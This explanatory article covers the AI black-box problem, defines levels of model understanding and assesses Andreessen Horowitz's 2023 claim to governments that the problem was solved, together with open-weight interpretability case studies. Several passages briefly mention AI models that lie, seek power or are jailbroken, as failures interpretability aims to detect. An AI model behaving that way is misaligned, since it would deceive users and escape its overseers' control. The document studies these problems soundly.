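# Claims that the AI black-box problem has been solved

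## What "black box" means and what solving it would require

An AI system is a black box if people can observe its inputs and outputs but can't explain how it gets from one to the other. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are black boxes in this sense, because nobody, including their developers, can explain in detail why a particular question led to a particular answer. Whether this problem had been solved became a political question in 2023, when the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American and British governments that recent advances had resolved it. "Solved" can mean several things, and in the weakest sense the problem never existed.

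Opacity causes practical problems. In *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), the philosopher Carlos Zednik writes that engineers struggle to repair a system they cannot understand, regulators cannot check whether it processes data fairly, and people affected by it may be unable to use their rights under European data protection law. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, adds in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers who cannot see how a model works cannot predict harmful behaviour well or rule it out.

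### How a language model comes about

An ordinary program follows instructions that somebody wrote. In Amodei's example, a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a programmer added that function. A language model contains no such instructions for what it writes. People design its architecture (usually a variant of the transformer), which fixes how many numbers the model contains and how it combines them. They also write the training procedure and choose the text the model learns from.

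In rough outline, a model starts training with arbitrary numbers. A training program feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the actual next word, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that would have made the right word more likely. After an enormous number of these corrections, the model can produce fluent text and do a good deal of arithmetic and translation. Nobody picked the final values or wrote the rules that the finished model follows. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, often says that such systems are grown more than they are built. Amodei extends the comparison to a gardener who supplies water, sunlight and a trellis but cannot foresee the exact shape of the plant.

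Taken singly, the numbers are simple. LibreTexts' *Perceptrons*, a chapter of an open textbook, introduces an early type of artificial neuron through the decision whether to go to a cheese festival. The neuron has three inputs, each 1 for yes or 0 for no: is the weather good, will a partner come along, is the festival near public transport? It multiplies the inputs by three weights, 6, 2 and 2, adds the results and compares the sum with a threshold of 5. The output is 1 (go) if

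6x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ > 5

and 0 (stay at home) otherwise. Good weather alone gives 6, so the output is 1. Bad weather with company and a nearby station gives 0 + 2 + 2 = 4, so the output is 0. Lower the threshold to 3 and that same 4 is enough to go. Changing one number has produced a different rule.

This example contains most of the field's vocabulary. The *weights*, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that then stay the same for every input (the term commonly includes the threshold too). The *activations* are the numbers the network computes for a particular input, here the sum and the output for one weekend. A *neuron* is one computing unit, and researchers can read its activation for any input. Modern networks mostly use neurons that give a graded output instead of a yes or no. A large language model has billions of weights, and each neuron is connected to thousands of others.

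The festival neuron is easy to understand because a person labelled its inputs, which training does not do. Without those labels, only the numbers 6, 2, 2 and 5 remain, and the same numbers could equally well be used for a decision about a loan or a diagnosis.

*Interpretability* research tries to explain a trained model's behaviour from its weights and activations. It is *mechanistic* when it seeks the actual steps of the computation. Researchers began with single neurons, and in image models they found some that responded to cars or wheels. In language models, as Amodei recounts, most neurons turned out to be *polysemantic*, meaning that they responded to several apparently unrelated things. He attributes this to a model's ability to represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading the concepts across overlapping groups of neurons. Researchers therefore look for *features*, which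 are patterns of activation they can match to a concept a person can name. One common tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network trained to split a model's activations into many features, with few active at once. Anthropic used it to find over 30 million features in a single medium-sized model, including one for hedging or hesitating.

Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second, so no human could have followed its calculations as it made them. But its engineers could have explained what every number in it meant and predicted, with some confidence, what changing one would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares contrast this with modern AI in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of advanced AI. They put interpretability at less than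 a thousandth of the way to Deep Blue's standard, though they are advocates and admit that they did not calculate the figure. The contrast does not depend on it. Deep Blue was not a black box to its builders, because they had put each number there for a purpose. No one assigned purposes to the numbers in a language model, so reading them faster would not explain what they do.

### Four things "we understand the model" can mean

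Someone who claims to understand a model may mean any of these:

1. We can read every number in it.
2. We know how its makers built and trained it.
3. We can name some of its internal parts, and we have tested them by changing them.
4. We can explain and predict its behaviour well enough to rule out specified failures.

Level 1, reading the numbers, takes almost no effort because a neural network is a file on a computer. Anyone who downloads a model with *open weights*, which its developer has released to the public, has level 1 in full but may still lack level 2, knowledge of how the model was made, since the developer can withhold the training data and code. The numbers also don't explain much by themselves. Zednik points out that developers typically have access to all the parameter values and are often the first to ask for further explanation. The effect of one value depends on many others,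 and what a network has learned often does not map neatly onto individual weights.

A developer who has trained a model has both level 1 and level 2, but may still be unable to name any of the model's working parts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that the strategies a model learns "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to asking how a car's differential works (the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds) and getting a lecture on quantum fields. The physics does govern the gears, but the lecture doesn't answer the question. Knowledge of the training is also incomplete. Zachary Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) notes that mathematicians can prove that training a simple linear model will settle on a unique solution, whereas for deep networks nobody could guarantee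 in advance that training would work on a new problem.

Level 3 requires parts that researchers have both named and tested. Testing matters because a feature that becomes active whenever Texas is relevant might have no influence on the answer. To check this, Anthropic researchers asked the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas being in Texas became active, followed by features for Austin being the Texan capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model's answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step of identifying the state, rather than simply recalling a memorised answer to the question.

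OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) went further on an easier target. The researchers trained small language models with nearly all the weights forced to zero, which leaves each neuron only a few connections and makes the network less tangled. One task was to close a piece of quoted text in the programming language Python with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The researchers cut the model down to the smallest set of connections that could still do the task. In that circuit, one part detects a quotation mark, another registers its type, and a third copies the type to the end of the quoted text. The circuit still worked when they removed the rest of the model, and the model failed when they deleted those few connections. This showed that the circuit was both sufficient and necessary for this one behaviour.

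Level 3 can already be useful. Yudkowsky describes a demonstration in which the research lab Transluce investigated why a small model kept ranking 9.11 above 9.9. Some of the strongest activations related to dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, and 9.11 does come after 9.9 in dates and verses. When the researchers suppressed the date and Bible verse activations, the model ranked the numbers correctly. Yudkowsky praised the work but said the same bug in a five-line program would have been trivial to fix.

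None of this amounts to level 4. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation even on short prompts, that some of the mechanisms it shows may be artefacts of the tools, and that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words. OpenAI acknowledges that its sparse models are much smaller than the leading ones and that large parts of them remain uninterpreted. The accompanying paper, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, says that keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is an open challenge.

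Besides scale, another difficulty is that a part of a model with one known function may also have others. In Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives the deliberately silly example of a neuron that responds to pointed objects but could, in combination with one for socks, be part of a plan to take over the world. To rule that out, researchers would need a complete account of what the neuron does, and they have no agreed way to tell when an account is complete. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) lists the lack of accepted measures of faithfulness and completeness among the field's main problems.

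Reaching level 4 would mean being able to guarantee some things about a model's behavior without having to forecast every output. Deep Blue's engineers could not have forecast its moves against Kasparov, or they could have beaten him themselves, but they could presumably rule out an illegal move. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) gives a comparable guarantee for small transformers trained to pick the largest of a handful of numbers, proving mathematically that their accuracy cannot fall below a stated figure. One way to prove this, without understanding the network, is to run it on every possible input and count the errors, which is feasible for a toy model but not for a language model. A shorter proof has to exploit how the network works. Across 102 proof strategies, the researchers found that shorter proofs seemed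 to need more mechanistic understanding, and that a more faithful understanding gave a tighter guarantee. They also found that small errors with no pattern to them were an obstacle, because these accumulate from one step of the proof to the next.

For large models, the closest thing to a description of level 4 is the "brain scan" that Amodei wants. It would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems in a state-of-the-art model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). He writes that the only way to discover a jailbreak at present is to try it. Testing of this kind cannot show that no failures remain.

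### Explanations from outside the model

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a decision that a separate method produces afterwards, such as a ranking of the inputs that mattered most. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* distinguishes it from transparency, which concerns how the model itself works, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by this distinction. A diagnostic system that points a doctor to similar past cases is informative even if it doesn't reveal how it works, and *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) maintains that the ethical side of the black-box problem in medicine can be addressed before there is a technical solution. But an account can be plausible and still be wrong about the mechanism, and Lipton warned that developers might, deliberately or not, end up optimising for plausibility. A model's description of its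 own reasoning carries the same risk. When asked how it got 95 from 36 + 59, Claude describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, but when Anthropic looked inside the model, it found one path estimating the rough size of the sum and another working out the last digit. A plausible post-hoc explanation therefore does not establish level 3, let alone level 4.

### When a claim is overstated

Zednik adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's definition of opacity, on which a system is opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements that matter for explaining it. Which elements matter depends on the person's role. In Zednik's example of a loan-scoring system, a bank teller needs to know what the input fields and the risk score mean, while an engineer needs to know how the system gets from one to the other. A claim that "we" can now explain a model is therefore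 incomplete unless it specifies who can explain it and at what time.

An *overstated claim* is one that is stronger than the evidence available when the speaker made it, whether or not the speaker knew better. Applying the term requires the exact wording, because a paraphrase easily loses a qualification or adds a boast. The next step is to identify which level the wording asserts. Lipton asked that any assertion about interpretability "should fix a specific definition", but public claims seldom do. If the wording fits more than one level, the best guide is how the speaker uses it. Someone who tells a legislature that it need not worry about unpredictable failures is relying on level 4, even if the sentence is about recent progress. The last step is to compare the claim with the evidence available at the time. Later findings should not count for or against it.

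The last thing to check is how a claim is hedged, because hedges can change the verdict. OpenAI wrote that its most interpretable models "appear to contain" circuits like the one for quotation marks, and that the findings were no guarantee for more capable systems. This is a level 3 claim about small models, supported by level 3 evidence, so it passes. A headline saying that OpenAI can now see how its AI thinks would fail on the same evidence, since most readers would assume it to include ChatGPT. Hedges also need to reach the people who hear the claim, and a minister who has read only the press release won't have seen the limitations section of the technical paper.

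## Andreessen Horowitz tells governments the problem is solved, 2023

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz started in 2009. It invested early in Facebook, Slack and Lyft, and later in many AI companies. By autumn 2023, nearly a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, its partners were also urging governments not to adopt strict rules for AI models.

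Such rules were starting to look likely. Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, was hosting forums where outside experts briefed senators on AI. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that directed the government to draw up guidelines for testing AI models and required some developers to report to it. Days later Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit, where government representatives signed a statement supporting a role for governments in testing. The case for outside testing rests partly on the opacity of AI models. If developers could find every dangerous tendency by inspecting a model, there would be much less need for anyone else to test it. Andreessen Horowitz told both governments that opacity was no longer a problem.

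### Four documents, two wordings

Marc Andreessen made the claim first, in a written statement for Schumer's second AI Insight Forum, held on 24 October 2023 on the theme of innovation. The U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* lists him among the guests. Andreessen acknowledged that people who want safety guidelines often bring up the black-box nature of AI, but wrote that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem".

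On 3 November, four days after Biden signed the executive order, the firm published a letter to the president setting out its concerns. The letter repeats the claim in slightly different words: "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". This time people from outside the firm signed it. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, name Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and a dozen others. The Press Herald reported that the signatories also included the heads of the programming tools company Replit (Amjad Masad), the French AI developer Mistral (Arthur Mensch) and the e-commerce company Shopify (Tobi Lütke). LeCun had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on neural networks, so a White House official could reasonably have taken his signature to mean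 that an expert had checked the technical content.

Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, put Andreessen's October sentence before the Senate again on 6 December, at the eighth forum. Casado (2023) repeated it word for word in *Written Statement of Martin Casado*, in a section headed "Prohibition of Open Source AI". Schumer (2023) said in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* that the forum was about the long-term risks of AI and "preventing doomsday scenarios".

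The firm also sent written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, which was holding an inquiry into large language models, but the date of the submission is uncertain. The call for evidence ran from July to September 2023, according to *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*, a summary by the British trade association techUK. If the firm met that deadline, the British document is the earliest of the four. But Yudkowsky and Soares place it after the letter to Biden, and committees do accept late submissions. The committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), was ordered to be printed on 29 January 2024. The submission therefore most likely dates from between early November 2023 and late January 2024.

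Much of the British text repeats the American text with the country changed. Casado told the senators that America's work on AI was intertwined with "our democratic fabric". In Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, the same passage describes the United Kingdom and "its democratic fabric", and the warning about China before it is nearly identical. The firm evidently adapted a standard text for each audience, and that text included the sentence about the black box.

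The two versions of that sentence compare as follows.

| Part of the sentence | Both Senate statements | Letter to Biden and British evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who raises the problem | "proponents of AI safety guidelines" | "advocates for AI safety guidelines" |
| The problem | the reasoning behind a model's conclusions is not "explainable" | the logic behind a model's conclusions "is not transparent" |
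| What has happened | "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" | "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" |
| The consequence | "ensuring the integrity of open source code models" | "thereby ensuring the integrity of open-source code models" |

In both versions, the firm claimed without qualification that the problem was solved. It named no advance, laboratory or paper in any of the four documents. Someone revised the sentence at least once but changed only its style.

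### Why the firm needed the problem to be solved

Casado's statement lays out the surrounding argument. He lists three kinds of harm that would follow from banning or restricting *open source* AI, meaning AI that anyone may inspect, change and pass on. The first is a loss of safety and security, and the sentence about the black box comes at the end of that paragraph. The reasoning before it goes like this:

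1. Open source code is public, so thousands or even millions of people look through it for flaws.
2. They find the flaws quickly and repair them, whereas flaws in a closed system may go unnoticed for a long time.
3. This scrutiny makes open source software safe, and "makes overbearing regulations unnecessary".

The second step is plausible for ordinary software because programmers write code that other programmers can read. A reviewer who finds a line that accepts any password can see that it is a mistake. But a language model's file contains only unlabelled numbers, so the comparison fails at the second step unless somebody can explain what the numbers do. Safety advocates were making this objection, and Casado's only reply to it is the one sentence.

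The argument also shows how strong the firm's claim was. For public scrutiny to protect people from a model's failures in the way Casado describes, reviewers would need level 4, which would let them rule out specified failures. Level 3, at which researchers have named and tested some of a model's parts, would not be enough, because reviewers could still miss a flaw in the rest. It would also fit the phrase "recent advances" but not the word "solved". The firm cannot have meant level 1 or level 2, since nobody doubted that developers could read a model's numbers or knew how they had trained it.

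Post-hoc explanations, which many companies already sold or used in 2023, can be plausible and wrong, so a reviewer could not rely on them to find flaws. Reading "explainable" as a reference to them would therefore not support the firm's claim. In a paragraph about finding vulnerabilities, "integrity" most naturally means that the models are sound. In computer security, the word often means that nobody has tampered with a file. Anyone can check that by comparing the file's digital fingerprint with that of the original, without explaining any of the model's reasoning.

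Casado opens his statement by complaining that people who predict catastrophe offer "minimal or no data", and he asks for policy "grounded in factual, data-driven analysis". That is reasonable, and by the same standard, a claim that a decades-old scientific problem had been solved needed at least one reference.

### The rest of the case for open models

Most of what the firm argued in 2023 did not depend on its claim that the black-box problem was solved. Casado's second point was about regulatory capture, in which companies shape their industry's rules to their own advantage. He warned that burdensome rules would leave a few large corporations in charge of AI, able to set its values and influence what people believe. His third point was that universities cannot afford to train large language models, so academics could not contribute without access to open ones. He added that America could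 lose its lead over China if regulation held back its start-ups.

Others in the industry shared the worry about competition. Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, told the Press Herald that governments should not pick winners by making rules that only the largest firms could satisfy. Andrew Ng, who helped found Google's AI lab, expected lobbyists for the big technology companies to influence the rules at the expense of small ones. Casado said that reporting requirements would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop, and that the leading AI companies did not speak for most of the people who had contributed to the industry. There was some basis for the suspicion, since Google, Microsoft and OpenAI openly favoured regulation, and Microsoft's president had supported licensing by an independent government body. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive,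 cautioned governments against damaging competition.

Horowitz was still making the argument some months later. In Axios' *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), he called parts of Biden's order, including its approach to open source software, "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". The firm invests in start-ups that would have to bear the cost of any rules, which is a reason to check its arguments but doesn't make them wrong.

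Casado's point about universities is hard to reconcile with his claim about the black box, because academics use open models partly to try to work out how the models function. Transluce's demonstration with 9.11 and 9.9, for example, used a small open model, Llama 3.1. Casado could have argued that the black-box problem was serious and that open models would help more people work on it. That would have been an honest case for openness, supported by good evidence. But he would have had to concede that the problem was unsolved, and a senator might then have asked what should happen in the meantime.

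### What researchers had shown by October 2023

Since the firm named no advance, the fairest test is to take the best candidate, probably Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. It came out in early October 2023, about three weeks before Andreessen's statement. A monosemantic unit responds to one thing that a person can name. The paper was important because it offered a way past polysemantic neurons, which respond to several things and had made language models hard to interpret. Amodei writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could work out what such models were doing, so evidence that some of it could be interpreted was significant.

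The researchers studied 512 neurons in a very small model, a transformer with a single layer. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each time the small model processes a word or part of a word, these neurons produce a list of 512 activations. Most of the neurons were polysemantic, so a researcher could not identify concepts just by reading the list.

The sparse autoencoder takes this list, which can be called *x*, and converts it into a longer list of feature activations, *f*. In the version that the researchers examined most closely, *f* has 4,096 entries, eight times as many as there are neurons. The autoencoder then has to rebuild the original 512 numbers from the features alone. If *x̂* is its reconstruction, training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

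‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*₄₀₉₆)

The first term measures how far the reconstruction is from the original. The second adds up the feature activations, none of which can be negative, so every feature the autoencoder uses adds to the penalty. The researchers choose the number λ, which sets the size of this penalty. The total is usually lowest when the autoencoder describes each input with a handful of features and leaves the rest at zero. The formula doesn't measure whether the features are meaningful, but the researchers hoped that people could also understand a description with few active features.

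The approach largely worked. The features included ones for DNA sequences, Hebrew and Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13 per cent of the model's training text but 81 per cent of the text on which the Arabic feature was active, and the share rose to 98 per cent where the feature was strongly active. No single neuron picked out Arabic script in this way. The researchers also tested some features by changing their activation. When they increased the activation of the Arabic feature, the model produced Arabic text.

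The paper also shows that the list of features left out some of what the neurons contributed. When the researchers replaced the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model's predictions got worse, by about a fifth as much as if they had switched off the 512 neurons. Larger autoencoders split one feature into several narrower ones, and there was no obvious point at which the features could be called the model's true parts. The model was also far too small to hold a conversation. Whether the method would work on a commercial model was still unknown, and Anthropic took up that question in another paper seven months later.

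*Towards Monosemanticity* is good level 3 evidence about parts of one tiny model. It does not reach level 4 even for that model, because the researchers could not account for everything the 512 neurons did. Anthropic was optimistic when it announced the result and suggested that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was more engineering than science, but it did not say that the problem was solved.

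The firm could accurately have said that researchers had recently learned to split the activations of a very small model into parts, many of which people can name. That would have been worth telling the Senate, but it would not have answered the objection to open models, because safety advocates were worried about large models. The firm gave no reference, so outsiders cannot rule out that it had other work in mind. But no method available in October 2023 could explain the reasoning of a large language model in general, and the researchers best placed to know of one said so.

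### Rebuttals and admissions

Most of the surviving public rebuttals date from 2024, well after the documents. The Senate held its forums in private, so it is hard to know whether anyone there challenged Andreessen or Casado.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the most direct critic. In a remark quoted by Yudkowsky and Soares, he said that almost any machine learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". *Lies and deception*, a 2024 article co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely about the firm's later campaign against a Californian AI bill, quotes Nanda describing the claim as "massively against the scientific consensus". His judgement carries particular weight because interpretability is his own field, and he would have good reason to publicise its success.

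Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who did early work on sparse autoencoders, said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Yudkowsky and Soares quote this as the conventional view among researchers, and it is not clear that Gao was replying to Andreessen Horowitz. His remark is still useful evidence because he worked on the technique that the firm could most plausibly have had in mind, at a competitor of the company that published *Towards Monosemanticity*. He also spoke after more months of progress than Andreessen Horowitz had to go on in 2023.

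Two people on the firm's side then conceded the point in posts on X, both by 7 June 2024. Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, said he "hadn't proofread" it and called the statement "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". He runs a start-up that aims to build artificial general intelligence, so he could probably have spotted the error if he had been looking for it. His explanation suggests that he signed because he agreed with the letter's general position on regulation, as many people do with open letters, and so his signature was not evidence for the technical claim.

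Casado's admission matters more, since he had made the claim to the Senate in his own name. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, he acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. Lovely calls this a retraction, and neither account quotes Casado's exact words. Lovely adds that months later Casado still had the claim pinned to the top of his X profile. Neither Casado nor the firm responded to a request for comment on the article.

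Carmack appears to be the only outside signatory who has publicly addressed the sentence. LeCun's view would be the most informative, because he is an expert on neural networks and Nanda's remark about what researchers should have known applies directly to him. But LeCun may, like Carmack, have signed without reading the letter line by line.

### Whether anyone corrected the record

A retraction on X does not reach a Senate office or a House of Lords committee, so to correct the record the firm would have had to write to the people it had originally addressed or ask them to attach a note to the documents. In a December 2025 version of their page, Yudkowsky and Soares write that, to the best of their knowledge, neither the firm nor any signatory had contacted the American or British government to make a correction.

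In April 2026, the U.S. Senate page for the second forum still listed Andreessen's statement, and the copy of Casado's statement on Schumer's site contains the original sentence with no correction attached. This suggests that neither statement was corrected, but an office that received a private letter might never have updated an old web page. Yudkowsky and Soares are critics of the firm's position and cannot see its correspondence. As of October 2026, there is no known correction of any of the four documents, but a private one remains possible.

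### Error, carelessness or lie

Several critics, including Lovely and his co-author, have called the sentence a lie, and a reader of the forum LessWrong wrote of "bald faced lies to major governments". A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. The sentence was clearly overstated, since Casado and Carmack both agree that it was wrong and the evidence against it was available in October 2023. There is much less evidence about what anyone at the firm believed when they wrote it.

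The main reason to think the firm lied is the size of the error. If Nanda is right that no reasonable misreading of the research leads to "solved", then whoever wrote the sentence either knew it was wrong or did not look at the research. The firm also used the sentence at least four times over several weeks, in documents adapted for different readers, so it had several chances to check. It also stood to gain, because the sentence removed the main technical objection to its argument.

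But all of this fits carelessness nearly as well. Nanda was describing what a machine learning researcher should have known, and the two partners who signed the Senate statements made their names in other fields, Andreessen with web browsers and Casado with computer networks. People can copy an error in a standard text from one document to the next without thinking about it again. Carmack's account shows that at least one technically expert signatory did not read closely. Nobody has published drafts or internal messages that would show who wrote the sentence, what it relied on, or whether anyone objected.

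Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, suggested a third explanation in *EIS XIII Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May* (2024). He argued that Anthropic was overselling its interpretability work, and that the way it presented results "seems to have led to" the claim in Andreessen Horowitz's policy document. On this account, the firm believed Anthropic's enthusiastic presentation of its results. One reader objected that Anthropic's team had always been clear that the problem was far from solved, so the error was the firm's alone. Casper accepted this as basically fair, but still thought it worth asking where politicians and the public get the idea that interpretability is solved. He suggested that researchers should write with an eye to how others might misuse their words.

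The timing fits Casper's explanation, as *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared only weeks before Andreessen's statement. But there is no direct evidence for it, and the firm has never said that it relied on Anthropic's work. If it did, someone wrongly extended a result about a one-layer model to AI models in general, a mistake that reading the paper's first page would have prevented.

Casado's motives in 2023 are uncertain, but by June 2024 he had accepted that the sentence he submitted to the Senate was false. If he did not then write to correct it, he can be criticised for that, whatever he believed in 2023.

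## The argument that open weights make a model transparent

Andreessen Horowitz's argument that outside scrutiny makes open models safer does not depend on its false statement about the black box. Digital rights groups and academics with no stake in the firm's investments make similar arguments. The argument starts from ordinary software, where openness has a good record.

### The case from open-source software

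The usual argument, which Casado gave the Senate, is that people find flaws in public code quickly because so many can look for them. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, an essay on Andreessen Horowitz's site, quote a maxim they credit to Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system: "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". They add that 78 per cent of business users in a Linux Foundation survey said open source improves security. The foundation promotes open source, and opinions are weak evidence about the number of flaws. Stronger evidence is that power grids and operating theatres run on open-source software.

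Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it carefully. Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until 2014, and attackers could use it to read passwords from the memory of web servers. Once researchers found it, though, they could point to the cause. The program sent back as much data as another computer asked for, without checking how much that computer had sent. The fix was short, and any competent programmer could see why it worked.

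For AI, the best version of the argument compares open models with closed ones. It claims only that many testers will find more flaws than a few, even if none of them understands the model well. Outsiders can usually only send questions to a closed model and read its answers. The developer can limit their tests, or replace the model so that nobody can repeat an earlier result. People who download an open model can run any test they like on a copy that stays the same, and others can check their findings. Opacity is no reason to prefer closed models, because the developer of a closed model can't explain its reasoning either.

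The analogy with open-source software holds that far, and it also holds for the code around a model, which is ordinary software and has ordinary bugs. It fails for the model itself because reviewers can't read a model the way they read code.

The assumption that open weights make a model transparent is easier to make because "black box" has two meanings. Auditors say they have "black-box access" when they can only send inputs and see outputs, and "white-box access" when they can also see the weights and activations. Open weights give everybody white-box access, so in the auditors' sense an open-weight model is not a black box. But the safety advocates of 2023 were complaining about a lack of explanations, and publishing the weights doesn't provide any.

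### What a release contains

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for a report on open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, was responsible for the report. In *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA asked the public how policy on open-source software is "analogous (or not)" to the release of weights, and which parts of a model an evaluator needs. Those were the right questions, because developers call a model open after publishing very different things.

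| Part of a release | What an outsider can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Run the model on any input (given code that fits them), record its activations, change parts of it and watch the effect | What the numbers do, and why training produced them |
| Code to run the model | See the order of the calculations and find ordinary software bugs | Nearly everything about what the model has learned |
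| Training code | See how the developer corrected the model and which goals it set | What the model learned in pursuing those goals |
| Training data | Check whether the model saw a given text, such as private records or the questions of a test | How the model uses what it saw |

Some developers also publish documentation, such as test results and a description of intended uses. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that "open" may mean the weights alone or much of the surrounding recipe, and that these help people building on a model to different degrees. The difference also matters to people checking a model, because an outsider who has only the weights and finds a strange behaviour can't search the training text for its source.

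Even a complete release gets outsiders only to level 2, which the developer already has. Outsiders still have to work out the rest through research.

Code is a very small part of a model like Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in July 2024. The model has about 8 billion weights, while Meta's reference code for the network is a few hundred lines of Python, not counting general-purpose libraries. A programmer could read the code in an afternoon, but reading the weights at one per second would take about 250 years.

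Reading the code also reveals very little about how the model behaves. Meta published a base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which continues whatever text it receives, and an Instruct version with further training in answering questions. The same code runs both, and they behave differently because their weights differ. A reviewer who studied only the code could not tell which version would answer a question and which would only continue the text.

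Suppose an ordinary program ranks 9.11 above 9.9. A reviewer might find that a programmer had reused a line written to compare software versions. The line splits each number at the point and compares the parts as whole numbers. It ranks 9.11 above 9.9 because 11 is more than 9, which is correct for versions but not for decimals. From that line, the reviewer can tell why the error happens and predict that the program will also rank 7.85 above 7.9. Replacing the line will fix every such case. Llama 3.1 8B made the same mistake with 9.11 and 9.9, but no line of its code is responsible.

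### How far researchers got with one wrong answer

The lab Transluce used this mistake in the demonstration that impressed Eliezer Yudkowsky. The demonstration is a good test of what open weights allow, because the researchers had to record the model's activations and then alter them partway through a calculation, and the usual interface to a closed model permits neither.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a description of every neuron in the Instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model has more than 450,000 neurons, too many for a team to describe by hand. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, the researchers gathered the pieces of text that activated each neuron most strongly and trained another AI model to summarise them in English. On automated measures, the descriptions were about as good as a human expert's.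 The result is impressive for an inexpensive method, but even an expert's description can be incomplete.

With the labels in place, the researchers asked their question and looked for strong activations, especially at the word "bigger". They found activations for dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses. Suppressing the activations for dates and verses corrected the answer, so those neurons must have had some influence on it, presumably because 9.11 is the later date.

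The experiment doesn't show how activity in those neurons turns into the words "9.11 is bigger", how the model compares decimals when it gets them right, or which other questions trigger the same fault. Suppressing those activations also isn't much of a repair, as the model might then do worse on questions about dates.

Other researchers could study the same error because anyone can download the model, and they have come to different conclusions. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, and varied only the layout of the prompt. The model was always wrong when the prompt was laid out as a question and answer, and always right when the layout was simpler. He then experimented with the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. When he copied the output of the heads in one layer from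 a successful run into a failing one, the model answered correctly, and copying in the other direction brought the error back. He attributes the error to the layout of the prompt, and his explanation does not involve dates.

Sandoval's experiment has weaknesses. He ran each layout a thousand times with the model set to choose the most probable next word, so the thousand runs are nearly one run repeated. He also reports that the fix works with any eight of the layer's even-numbered heads and with none of the odd-numbered ones. Head numbering is arbitrary in a transformer's design, so this result needs replicating before anyone relies on it.

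According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how models handle numbers, the error arises because models read text in chunks. A model often receives 9.11 as "9", "." and "11", and 9.9 as "9", "." and "9", and then wrongly compares 11 with 9, as if they were parts of version numbers. Chunking can't fully explain Llama's error, because both of Sandoval's layouts contained the same two numbers, presumably split in the same way, and the model was wrong in only one of them.

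Sandoval also tried four other pairs of numbers. His results can be used to check the simplest form of each of the other two explanations. The table shows the answer each explanation predicts and what the model did in the question-and-answer layout.

| Pair | If the model compares 11 with 9 and so on | If the model reads the numbers as dates | What the model answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
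| 8.7 and 8.12 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | wrong | no prediction, as 7.85 is not a date | right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Neither explanation predicts the correct answers. The September 11 attacks might make 9.11 a special case for the date explanation, but then 10.11 should have caused no trouble. In his own account, Sandoval writes that his fix works whenever the error appears, but it failed on 10.9 and 10.11. Five pairs are too few to settle the question, and each explanation may be partly true. Still, a reviewer could have predicted every result for the faulty software line without running the program.

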